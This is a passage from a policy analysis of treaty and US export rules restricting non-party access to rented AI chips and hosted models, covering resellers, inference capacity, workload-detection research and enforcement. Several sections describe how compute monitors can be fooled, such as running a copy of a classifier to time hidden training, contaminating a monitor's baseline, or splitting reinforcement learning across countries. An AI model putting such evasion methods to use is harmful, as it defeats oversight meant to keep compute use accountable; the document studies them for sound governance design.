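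Such a contract could require the reseller to identify any customer above the threshold, impose the same terms on any further reseller, allow audits and cut off customers on request. But customer information becomes less reliable each time a company passes it on. If each company in a chain of three passes on accurate details nine times out of ten, the data centre gets accurate details 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

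Contracts are also a weak way to enforce a public rule. If a reseller breaks its promise, the data centre can end the contract and claim damages, but it would lose the income, so it may prefer to overlook the breach. The government is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it. An AI agreement should therefore require member states to write the reseller's duties into law and make large resellers register. For rentals above the threshold, it could allow only one reseller between the data centre and the customer.

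The data centre operator can check some of a reseller's claims against network traffic, without opening anyone's files. Suppose a reseller says that fifty small firms share its 1,000 chips. If the chips exchange data constantly as one group for three weeks, a single customer is almost certainly training a model on all of them, and the operator could ask the reseller for an explanation.

### Adding up sites and providers

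Counting linked data centres together stops an operator from splitting one large tenant between its own sites, but it does not stop a customer from splitting its rentals between unconnected operators. Each operator could run perfect checks, correctly find a rental below the threshold and lawfully provide the service, while the customer could have several times the permitted amount in total. Only someone who can see the customer's accounts with every operator can find that total.

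The parties could set up a register in which each provider records a customer's certified identity, its ultimate parent and the total processing performance (TPP) it is renting. The register would not need prices, code or project names. A provider would submit each order before accepting it and learn only whether the customer's corporate group would stay under the limit. This works for subsidiaries and affiliates that disclose their owners. A customer using five front companies would appear as five separate groups until an investigator connected them, and providers in states outside the agreement would not report.

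### Licences for states where chips may be diverted

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also required a licence to send advanced chips, and servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to WilmerHale, the requirement depends on the destination, regardless of the chips' intended use. Shipments to a Thai hospital and to a cloud company with Chinese customers both need a licence. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason.

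Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports detailing the products. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement in which transactions that involve only preapproved companies need no licence, according to Holland & Knight.

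The five-country licence lets officials ask questions before a shipment leaves, which is much easier than finding servers after they have disappeared. If the licence had existed in 2025, Aivres would have needed one to ship INF Tech's racks to Indosat, and BIS could have refused it or granted it on condition that Indosat reported who used the racks. BIS would have reviewed cases of suspected diversion as well as open rental.

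Requiring a licence for new chips sent to listed countries does not bring back chips that have already arrived, and customers can move to a country that is not on the list. Tencent reportedly rented compute in Japan, which is not listed. However, a large rental to Tencent there would now need a licence under the separate control on data centres, if the supplier or operator knew about it.

BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. An AI agreement would need to be more careful, because a country where chips are at risk of diversion might be a party to it. The agreement should state what puts a country on its list of diversion risks, for example chips that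 inspectors cannot find, and what the country can do to be removed. Otherwise a government that has accepted every limit on AI could lose its chip supply because of a few smugglers.

### Nvidia's own limit

ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it will refuse to supply any company that rents more than half of its graphics processors to Chinese firms. Because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips, such a rule can affect a Malaysian or Japanese data centre faster than a treaty could, but Nvidia can also change it overnight without a vote or a published reason.

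The limit resembles BIS's 50 per cent test, but Nvidia's limit reportedly applies to all of a customer's chips, whereas BIS's test applies to the computing power of a single data centre. A company with 20,000 chips split equally between two data centres could rent all of one to ByteDance and be exactly at Nvidia's limit, but BIS would regard ByteDance as the exclusive user of that data centre. If the company bought another 10,000 chips for customers elsewhere, ByteDance's share would fall to a third, well within Nvidia's limit, even though ByteDance would still be renting the same 10,000 chips.

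A percentage limit therefore protects better against companies that exist only to serve one Chinese customer than against large operators with many customers. Nvidia also has to rely on what its customers tell it, and it earns money from each sale. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked publicly whether Nvidia really knew its customer or was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia has since set up a board committee on export controls and national security. A seller's limit is a useful extra barrier, but a party could hardly count it as fulfilling a treaty duty unless the seller published the limit and let an outsider check the sales records.

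### Objections from the states and firms affected

Singapore and Malaysia have not defended diversion. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that the country would not let itself be "used to get around export controls", and it was checking whether companies had re-exported chips. Malaysia has required a permit for exports and transfers of US-made AI chips since July 2025. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres will also have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use.

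But both governments want the business. Malaysia said in the same statement that it welcomed investment in data centres. Singapore says it enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones, though it expects companies there to take them into account. That objection would lose most of its force if Singapore joined an AI agreement, because the restriction would then be its own law.

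The exemption for US companies is harder to defend. An American cloud company can receive chips in Johor without a five-country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The US government can argue that it has more control over American firms and gets monthly reports on their shipments. But a Malaysian company with equally good records gets no exemption, and customers who need chips quickly will choose the American one. An AI agreement should base such an exemption on audit and reporting requirements that a company from any party could meet.

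Pressure from partner governments has worked before. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Companies can comment on the current rule until 19 January 2027.

The industry's main complaints concern cost, privacy and legal risk. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the technology industry expects the Remote Access Security Act to raise compliance costs and may object to closer monitoring of users. According to CNBC's sources, Nvidia warned customers that the act could expose both Nvidia and its customers to legal action if Chinese companies used its chips abroad. Data-centre operators have the strongest grievance, since some built for Chinese tenants when US law appeared to allow it. BIS now tells operators to report themselves if such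 a tenant used more than half the capacity. An operator that does so gives the government evidence of conduct that its own lawyers may have approved.

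## Restricting inference and access to hosted models

After its thirty days are over, the developer in the invented case has a finished model and wants to sell answers from it. The developer no longer needs 1,000 chips in one place. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The developer could therefore rent one server from each of twenty providers and run a full copy of the model on each.

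### Why inference is harder to deny

In a large training run, the chips must exchange results constantly, so the customer needs many of them close together for weeks. Inference is easy to split across separate servers because servers answering different users don't need to exchange data. A limit on the size of a rental therefore restricts inference customers much less than training customers.

Cutting off a customer also disrupts inference less than training, because the developer only has to copy the model to another server rather than find another large cluster. Sending 500 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes less than seven minutes. Opening an account and setting up the software takes longer, but the service could be running again the same day.

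It is also difficult to identify the users of a hosted model. Suppose a company in party P hosts a model on rented servers and people in non-party N use it through a website. Only questions and answers cross the border. The data centre's customer is the company in P, which is permitted, and the data centre has no contact with the users. Only the company can check who they are, and it may have millions of them.

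### How much text 12 million TPP can produce

Hardware at the US threshold of 12 million TPP would need about 53 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, but it can run a great deal of inference. Models process and generate text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP for each active parameter, which is a parameter the model uses for that token. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs about 10^11 FLOP per token.

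At 16 bits, 12 million TPP corresponds to a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. If the chips reach 10 per cent of that:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.10 ÷ 10^11 = 750,000 tokens per second

Over a day that comes to about 65 billion tokens. The result changes in proportion to each assumption.

| Assumptions | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| 50 billion active parameters, 10 per cent of peak speed | 65 billion |
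| The same model at 2 per cent of peak | 13 billion |
| The same model at 30 per cent of peak | 194 billion |
| 5 billion active parameters, 10 per cent of peak | 648 billion |
| 500 billion active parameters, 10 per cent of peak | 6.5 billion |
| 500 billion active parameters, 2 per cent of peak | 1.3 billion |

The share of peak speed is the hardest of these to guess. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so it runs well below the 40 or 50 per cent assumed for training. The share rises when the chip serves many users at once. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to process users' questions and documents, which can exceed that needed to generate the answers, and the extra computation that very long texts require. The estimate is accurate to within about a factor of ten.

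Even so, 65 billion tokens a day would serve 13 million people using 5,000 tokens each, or keep 15,000 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. The allowance of 1 million TPP suggested earlier for small users would still permit 5.4 billion tokens a day. To hold a customer to 1 billion, a treaty would have to set the limit at about 185,000 TPP, or a dozen H100s, which is low enough that university departments would need licences.

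A capacity threshold suited to training hardly restricts inference. If parties want to treat training and inference differently, providers need to be able to tell them apart.

### What a provider can observe without reading customer data

A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but can infer little about the purpose from this, because a popular chatbot can also occupy thousands of chips for months. Traffic between the chips is a better indicator. Training one model on many servers produces regular bursts of data among all of them, whereas inference servers mostly exchange data with the outside world. The difference is less clear for a very large model that needs several servers for each answer.

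Power draw helps distinguish training from inference because training has stages that inference lacks. Both run text forward through the model. Training then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and updates the parameters. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

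Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well the readings that Nvidia chips already report can identify training. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work.

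As with identity checks, most flags would be wrong if few customers were secretly training models. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 inference customers were doing so and the classifier classified each customer once, only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, each time testing it on a family it had not seen. Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to catch, at 99.6 per cent or better, which is encouraging because large runs have to be spread out. The most successful disguises relied on knowing how the classifier worked. In one, the attacker ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. Against new disguises of this type, the improved classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent. Providers should therefore keep their detectors secret and change them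 often.

The provider controls the machine that reports the readings, so they are trustworthy when the suspect is a tenant, but much less so when the suspect is the data centre's operator, who could send an inspector false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would then need protected readings, a signed channel to the inspector and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

An inspector could instead measure the current directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier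 detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth scattered updates to a fraction of the parameters among long stretches of inference, and was detected 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra test for a dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent.

Both methods need examples of training to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a method in which the operator declares its work, the supply current during that work is recorded, and anything different is flagged. In a day's test, the method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched the declaration. One alarm is very little to extrapolate from, but at that rate the 758 H100s in the US threshold would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would therefore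 have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

The method also depends on the initial recordings containing only inference. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one disguised training run completely. Testing the monitor with a known, undisguised training job did not reveal the fault, because the monitor still caught that job. Customers could exploit this weakness if a provider let them supply their own sample of "normal" inference.

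These results are good, but they come from small trials. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million parameters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes looking for the rhythm of training in a whole building's total electricity use, but tests the idea on simulated power data. None of these studies monitored a working data centre with thousands of customers.

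### The problem of reinforcement learning

None of the three experiments included reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to teach models to reason and write code. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better attempts. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference and can take up most of the computation, so only the parameter adjustment looks like training.

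If a developer generates the model's attempts and updates the model on the same chips, a detector may still detect the updates. Rahman and Tajdari diluted training with up to twenty times as much inference, and their classifier still caught most of it, even when it had not been trained on that kind of dilution. But a developer can do the two jobs on separate machines in separate countries. Suppose generating the attempts takes nine-tenths of the computation. A developer in a non-party with 100 H100s at home could rent 900 more abroad to generate them, send the text home and update the model there. The run would go about ten times as fast, and because the rented chips would only perform inference, even a perfect classifier would find no training on them.

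The provider might also notice the new versions of the model that the customer would have to send at regular intervals, and output going in bulk to one address instead of to thousands of users. It can see the size and timing of these transfers without opening them. A company that generates training data for its own legitimate use would look similar, so these signs are a reason to question the customer but not to close the account. A treaty should also count the compute a developer uses to generate a model's training text towards that model's total FLOP, wherever the chips are. Otherwise nine-tenths of the run in this example would not count towards the limit.

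*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation, partly because models gain more ability from extra computation while they answer. It finds no complete framework for governing inference. The distinction still seems worth using for very large runs, where the traffic between chips is hard to hide, but it seems unreliable for smaller ones.

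### Confidentiality and encrypted computing

Businesses that rent raw capacity expect the provider not to look at their work, and confidential computing enforces this by keeping data encrypted even while the chips process it. Hospitals, for example, have good reasons to want this privacy. But a provider that cannot read the questions or answers cannot tell whether a customer is running a medical service in P or a chatbot for users in N.

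Encryption does not hide power draw, chip count or the volume of traffic, so the monitoring methods above should mostly still work, but they could also expose private information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way some models route their work. An inspector with a fast probe on every power cable might therefore learn more than the treaty's drafters intended. A treaty could reduce this risk by capping the sampling rate. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well when they cut the rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings a second, but someone would still have to check that secrets do not leak at the lower rate.

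Another remedy is to use confidential-computing hardware, some of which can issue a signed statement of which program it has loaded. A customer could agree to run an approved program that answers questions but has no code for updating a model, and the provider could check the signature without seeing the data. This would not reveal who was asking the questions or stop the split form of reinforcement learning. Researchers have also proposed chips that account for their own computation and can prove that certain operations did not take place, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the broader design as still at an early stage.

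### Permitted customers under the US rule

The US remote-access rule avoids most of this difficulty by counting chips regardless of their use, except those used for recommender systems. A covered company above the threshold therefore gains nothing by proving that it uses the chips only to run a chatbot.

The rule also applies when a permitted customer trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or is "providing SI models" to it (preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight). It is unclear whether answering a company's questions with a hosted model counts as providing the model. Jones Day describes models "that are provided to" covered entities, which sounds like handing over the model itself. But BIS also refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a user who sends a question to a hosted model gets indirect access to the chips.

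Suppose a Singapore company runs a chatbot on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells a subscription to a bank in Shanghai. Under the narrow reading, the Malaysian operator can ignore the bank. Under the wide reading, it has to decide how much capacity the bank receives. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but if the bank sends 2 per cent of the questions, its share is only about 317,000 TPP. WilmerHale already advises that the rule calls for more checks on these indirect customers, so a cautious operator would ask the Singapore company for its customer list, which the company would probably refuse to provide.

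Under earlier US terms for trusted data centres, which came with the AI Diffusion Rule and were reposted by CustomsMobile, operators needed permission to train the most advanced models for companies based outside a list of approved countries. This requirement did not cover API access or capacity rented for inference. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The November 2026 rule removed both the terms and the control on weights.

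That rule does not apply when an American developer's model answers a Chinese company's questions from servers in Virginia, so the main barrier to such access is the developer's own policy.

### How model developers exclude countries and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries and territories where they offer their services, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use its API from unlisted places, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from China. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use them through that service. A restriction on hosted models therefore has to bind everyone who sells access to a model, including the developer's partners.

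Restricting access by country does not cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore. Anthropic addressed this in September 2025 by also excluding organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve. In *Updating Restrictions of Sales to Unsupported Regions*, it argued that such companies could face legal pressure at home to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

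This is the closest existing equivalent to a treaty rule on hosted models, and a private company adopted it though no law required it. It has the usual problems of an ownership test. In the earlier ownership example, the rule would exclude Company C if Anthropic counted shares level by level, but not if it multiplied them along the chain. Anthropic can also drop the rule at any time, as Nvidia can with its limit.

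### Fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which lets a developer copy some of the other model's abilities without having its weights. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts came largely through commercial proxy services that resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

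OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee that month but gave no comparable counts. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its regional limits by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

These are the companies' own accusations against competitors. Anthropic based its attributions on clues such as internet addresses and request details, which it did not publish in full. The counts include only the accounts it found, so they show that large-scale evasion was possible but not how often the checks worked.

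This kind of campaign is hard to stop. Spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges is about 670 each, which a keen programmer might reach in a few weeks, so limits on each account would not have helped much. A limit on computing power would not have helped much either, because the value of the answers had little to do with the amount of computation behind them. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the whole campaign would have received 32 billion, about half a day's output from 12 million TPP in the calculation above. Producing them would have taken around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the amount at which monitoring of training would start under the Scher draft.

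Anthropic could find the accounts partly because it runs the model and sees how people use it. A provider of raw computing capacity would have had much less evidence.

### Three policies

Parties could ban only large rentals of capacity, ban access to hosted frontier models as well, or allow inference and monitor it.

| | Ban large capacity only | Also ban hosted frontier models | Allow inference and monitor it |
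|---|---|---|---|
| What non-parties lose | Rentals above the threshold, for any use | Those rentals and the most capable models | Large training runs |
| What stays open | Billions of tokens a day below the threshold; hosted models | Small rentals, open-weight models and fraudulent accounts | Inference on any scale, including text for reinforcement learning |
| Harm to civilians | Mostly to large national services | To everyone who uses the models | Least |
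| Main task | Adding up capacity | Identifying every user | Classifying work and investigating flags |

The case for banning non-parties from using hosted models is that they could run thousands of agents to write code for their own AI programmes, or copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. A ban would also give their governments the strongest reason to join the agreement, since voters and businesses would notice it at once.

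But a ban would mainly harm people who pose little danger. A clinic that uses a hosted model to translate patients' notes would lose access along with a weapons laboratory, and would be less able to work around the ban. States with strong AI industries would switch to their own models, so smaller and poorer non-parties would suffer most, although they pose the least danger. Many users would move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. A hosted model stays under the party's control because its operator keeps the weights and can refuse dangerous requests or close accounts. Anthropic's experience also suggests that determined developers would evade a ban that stopped honest users.

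Monitoring raw inference does the least harm, but no one has yet shown that the technology is good enough. Parties would be taking a large risk if they let non-party customers rent unlimited chips for "inference only" before detectors have been tested in working data centres, including on reinforcement learning disguised as inference.

Parties would probably do better to cap raw computing capacity regardless of its stated purpose, and to leave hosted models open up to a daily limit for each corporate group, above which customers would need a licence. With a limit of 1 billion tokens a day, a hospital network could process 200,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, while an AI laboratory could keep only about 230 agents running continuously. To enforce the limit, developers would have to share information about linked accounts, since a customer could otherwise use 24,000 false identities to claim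 24,000 allowances. Parties could still withhold particular abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, from non-party users while letting them use the rest.

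## Holding parties to the restriction and measuring its effect

A party that refuses non-party customers loses the sales immediately, while all the parties share the gain in safety. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a provider in party P gives up $1.44 million by turning away the developer in the invented case. If a provider in party Q then takes the order, that provider earns the money, the developer gets its model, and P gains nothing. P's regulator can foresee this, so it has a reason to relax enforcement too. Either government can do so without openly breaking the agreement, by leaving its licensing office short of staff, accepting thin evidence of ownership, or letting an investigation drag on for years.

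Many operators can't afford to lose a big tenant. According to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, the bank Natixis cites a cost model in which a cluster of Nvidia B200s, financed mostly by debt, must be rented out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs. If the same ratio held for the 1,000 H100s in the example, a fall in occupancy from 90 to 60 per cent would turn a monthly profit of $144,000 into a loss of $288,000. Lenders would suffer too. Southeast Asian data centres have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, 31 per cent of it from the region's banks. A finance ministry that supervises those banks may not want a strict cloud regulator.

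Large states have similar temptations. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Diplomacy can also hinder enforcement, as it may have when the United States delayed listing Megaspeed. According to VOA, President Trump said that both views within his administration were acceptable, one favoring a friendlier approach to China and the other accepting the risk of a confrontation.

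### Duties that other parties can check

An agreement could use several remedies, which differ in how much access and trust they need.

| Remedy | Access it needs | Trust it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Common minimum checks | Each party's rules and a sample of customer files | That regulators apply the rules they publish |
| Shared list of refused customers | Names and reasons from providers | That nobody uses the list to find business or punish critics |
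| Reports of large rentals | Customer, ultimate parent, TPP and dates | That the treaty's secretariat keeps commercial secrets |
| Audits of data centres | Buildings, usage logs and power records | That inspectors do not spy for their own governments |
| Penalties for lax parties | Evidence strong enough to accuse a government | That parties will vote against a powerful member |

Requiring the same checks of every provider stops any of them from winning customers by asking fewer questions. But in the shell-company experiments described earlier, firms in rich countries with plenty of rules often ignored those rules.

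Sharing a list of refused customers would warn Q's providers about the developer, but it would also show a dishonest provider who is eager to buy. The secretariat should therefore hold the list itself and answer only queries about a particular applicant. Each entry needs a reason, an expiry date and a way to appeal, because one provider's mistake could otherwise shut a customer out of cloud services in every party.

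Two types of report under the US remote-access rule could be models for reporting large rentals. A company that relies on the exception for recommender systems must tell BIS the covered customer's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks it made, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The monthly reports on shipments to US-headquartered buyers in the five listed countries give the product, quantity, TPP, destination, parties and ultimate parents, as National Law Review explains. A treaty secretariat that received both types of report could compare them. If P's data centres had received 50,000 H100s but only 20,000 were accounted for, the secretariat would know to send auditors to those data centres.

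Auditors can check a sample of rentals instead of every one. If 5 per cent of a party's large rentals break the rules, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.95^59). Auditors still have to recognise the violation, which may require ownership records as well as machine logs.

Fines have to account for undetected violations. If a forbidden rental earns $500,000 in profit and the authorities detect one in five, a fine below $2.5 million leaves the provider better off on average. But the fine is collected by the provider's own government, which may itself want the rentals to continue. The agreement therefore needs consequences for states too. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can offer a state help, then issue a caution, and finally suspend some of its rights under the treaty. An AI agreement could similarly suspend chip supplies, but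 that would do little to deter the United States, which controls most of them.

Under the remote-access rule, measures such as import restrictions against states that tolerate evasion are only possibilities, so a government can't tell which failing would bring which response. When BIS reviews licence applications for the five listed countries, it considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement, so a government that catches smugglers may get chips for its own companies more easily. An AI agreement could use the same incentive but publish the criteria and let someone other than the largest chip supplier apply them.

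### Who has the computing power

In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China had 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the real shares could differ noticeably.

Most newer estimates count chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. This ignores differences in memory and software. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, held by Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and various other buyers. After removing capacity set aside for the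 leading US AI developers, it estimates that about 9 million are available to rent. The four named companies are all American, so an agreement that included the United States would start with control over much of the rental market.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million that its companies rent abroad. It expects 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The rented share would rise from 22 to 32 per cent. Press accounts of IFP's work differ slightly. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) puts the rented share at 24 per cent for 2026 and places three-quarters of the foreign data centres in Southeast Asia. The Business Times puts these figures at 23 per cent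 and about two-thirds.

These figures are all uncertain. IFP itself calls rented computing "hard to measure", because providers rarely name their customers and Chinese companies disclose very little. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion piece estimated how much computing China's AI models need and reached almost the same total. It is mildly reassuring that two independent methods agree, but ChinaTalk claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude and named remote access as one of the two biggest unknowns.

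ChinaTalk estimated in April that rentals made up more than a third of China's compute. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at about a fifth, based on a new model. An official who compared the two estimates might think the US rule had cut the rented share by two-fifths, although the rule had not yet taken effect.

### Where refused customers can go

China's rentals equal only about a ninth of the 9 million chips available to rent, so if even a small share of the market stayed open to refused customers, it could replace a large part of what the parties refuse. The most obvious alternative is a data centre in another non-party, which can offer the same chips and software. But if the parties have also stopped selling new chips to that country, the data centre can rent out only the chips it already has. Refused customers would bid up the price, and the supply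 would shrink as the chips wore out. Under the US rule, moving to another country helps less, because the control on data centres applies worldwide. Natixis thinks that ByteDance's data centres in Finland could be affected and that deals in Japan are under review.

Smuggled chips are another source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would have been about a third of China's total. Smuggling may therefore have supplied a share similar to the one ChinaTalk attributed to rentals in April.

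Domestic chips are harder to use as substitutes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100. Replacing the developer's 1,000 H100s would therefore take nearly 1,700 of them, plus more power and cabling and probably some rewritten software. They are also in short supply. ServerNews reports an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide, mainly because China lacks high-bandwidth memory.

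That could change sooner than analysts expected. The Institute for Progress had thought Huawei would not match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now says its 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of that year, three quarters ahead of schedule, but the announcement doesn't show that it can make the chip in large numbers.

Older hardware can also fill part of the gap. An Nvidia A100, released in 2020, has slightly less than a third of an H100's speed at 16 bits, so the developer would need about 3,200 of them. At full power, they would use around 1.8 times as much electricity as the H100s. A well-funded laboratory could accept that, but it would have to find 3,200 A100s whose owners were willing to part with them. Many customers would rather rent current chips through a front company or a reseller.

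### An account of what the restriction denied

To judge the effect, parties should subtract the computing power that refused customers replace from the amount they lose. Suppose the restriction ends 100 units of rented compute, measured in H100-equivalent hours. Customers replace 40 units through outside suppliers, 15 through disguised rental and 10 with domestic chips:

100 − 40 − 15 − 10 = 35

The restriction has then denied them 35 units. The table gives the signs that investigators could look for.

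| Line | Units | Observable sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals ended | 100 | Lower occupancy in the parties' data centres | Another tenant may take the space within days, or the old one may have been leaving anyway |
| Outside suppliers | 40 | Higher rental prices and chip imports in non-parties | Demand for AI is rising everywhere, and traders may misstate a shipment's destination |
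| Disguised rental | 15 | New companies with very large orders; power use that does not fit the declared work | Honest start-ups look similar, and a good disguise leaves few signs |
| Domestic chips | 10 | Factory output, server purchases and power use at home | Production may have been growing already |
| Denied | 35 | Fewer, smaller or later training runs | Developers can keep runs secret or achieve more with less computation |

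The measured effect should include only replacements that the restriction caused. Chips that a non-party's factories would have made anyway do not count, even if they are useful to the refused customers. Investigators therefore need a forecast made before the restriction was announced, because customers may start moving to replacements as soon as they hear of it.

Growth in a state's own computing power can hide even a large loss of compute rented abroad. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast that China's "intelligent computing power" will rise by 87.9 per cent in 2026, to 2,576.5 exaflops (Global Times, *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, the increase equals about 1.2 million H100s, more than IFP's estimate of all the compute China rents abroad.

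Market shares can also mislead, because domestic makers can win nearly the whole market without replacing all the foreign chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese-made accelerators to take nearly 90 per cent of their home market in 2026, up from 45 per cent, and their shipments to grow by more than 83 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) also reports that 4 million units were sold in 2025, of which about 1.64 million were Chinese. An 83 per cent increase would bring Chinese sales to about 3 million. If that were 90 per cent of the market, the total would be about 3.3 million, down from 4 million the year before. This estimate is rough, because the two sets of figures may not cover the same chips.

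Trade statistics are better evidence when two countries record the same shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as disagreement over which country a shipment came from.

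Comparing price changes in parties and non-parties would remove some of the effect of a general rise in demand. If the price of renting an H100 rose 12 per cent in non-parties and 7 per cent in parties, the restriction might explain the difference of five percentage points. But refused customers free up capacity in the parties, which lowers prices there, so the difference would overstate the pressure on outside suppliers.

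Given these problems, the parties should publish the amount of compute denied as a range. If outside suppliers replaced between 30 and 50 units, disguised rental between 5 and 25, and domestic chips between 5 and 15, the amount denied could be from 10 to 60 units. Disguised rental is the hardest of the three to estimate, and test orders of the kind described earlier would help most there.

### What 35 units would mean

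IFP's figures give a rough estimate of how long China would take to replace the compute it lost. Without rentals, China has 3.6 million H100-equivalents now and would have 6 million at the end of 2027, so its other sources add around 200,000 a month. If it lost all 1 million H100-equivalents it rents, those sources would make up the loss in about five months. If it lost 35 per cent of them, as in the account above, that would take less than two months. The effect would be larger if the restriction also prevented future rentals. IFP forecasts 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and 35 per cent of that is 980,000, or nearly five months of growth from other sources.

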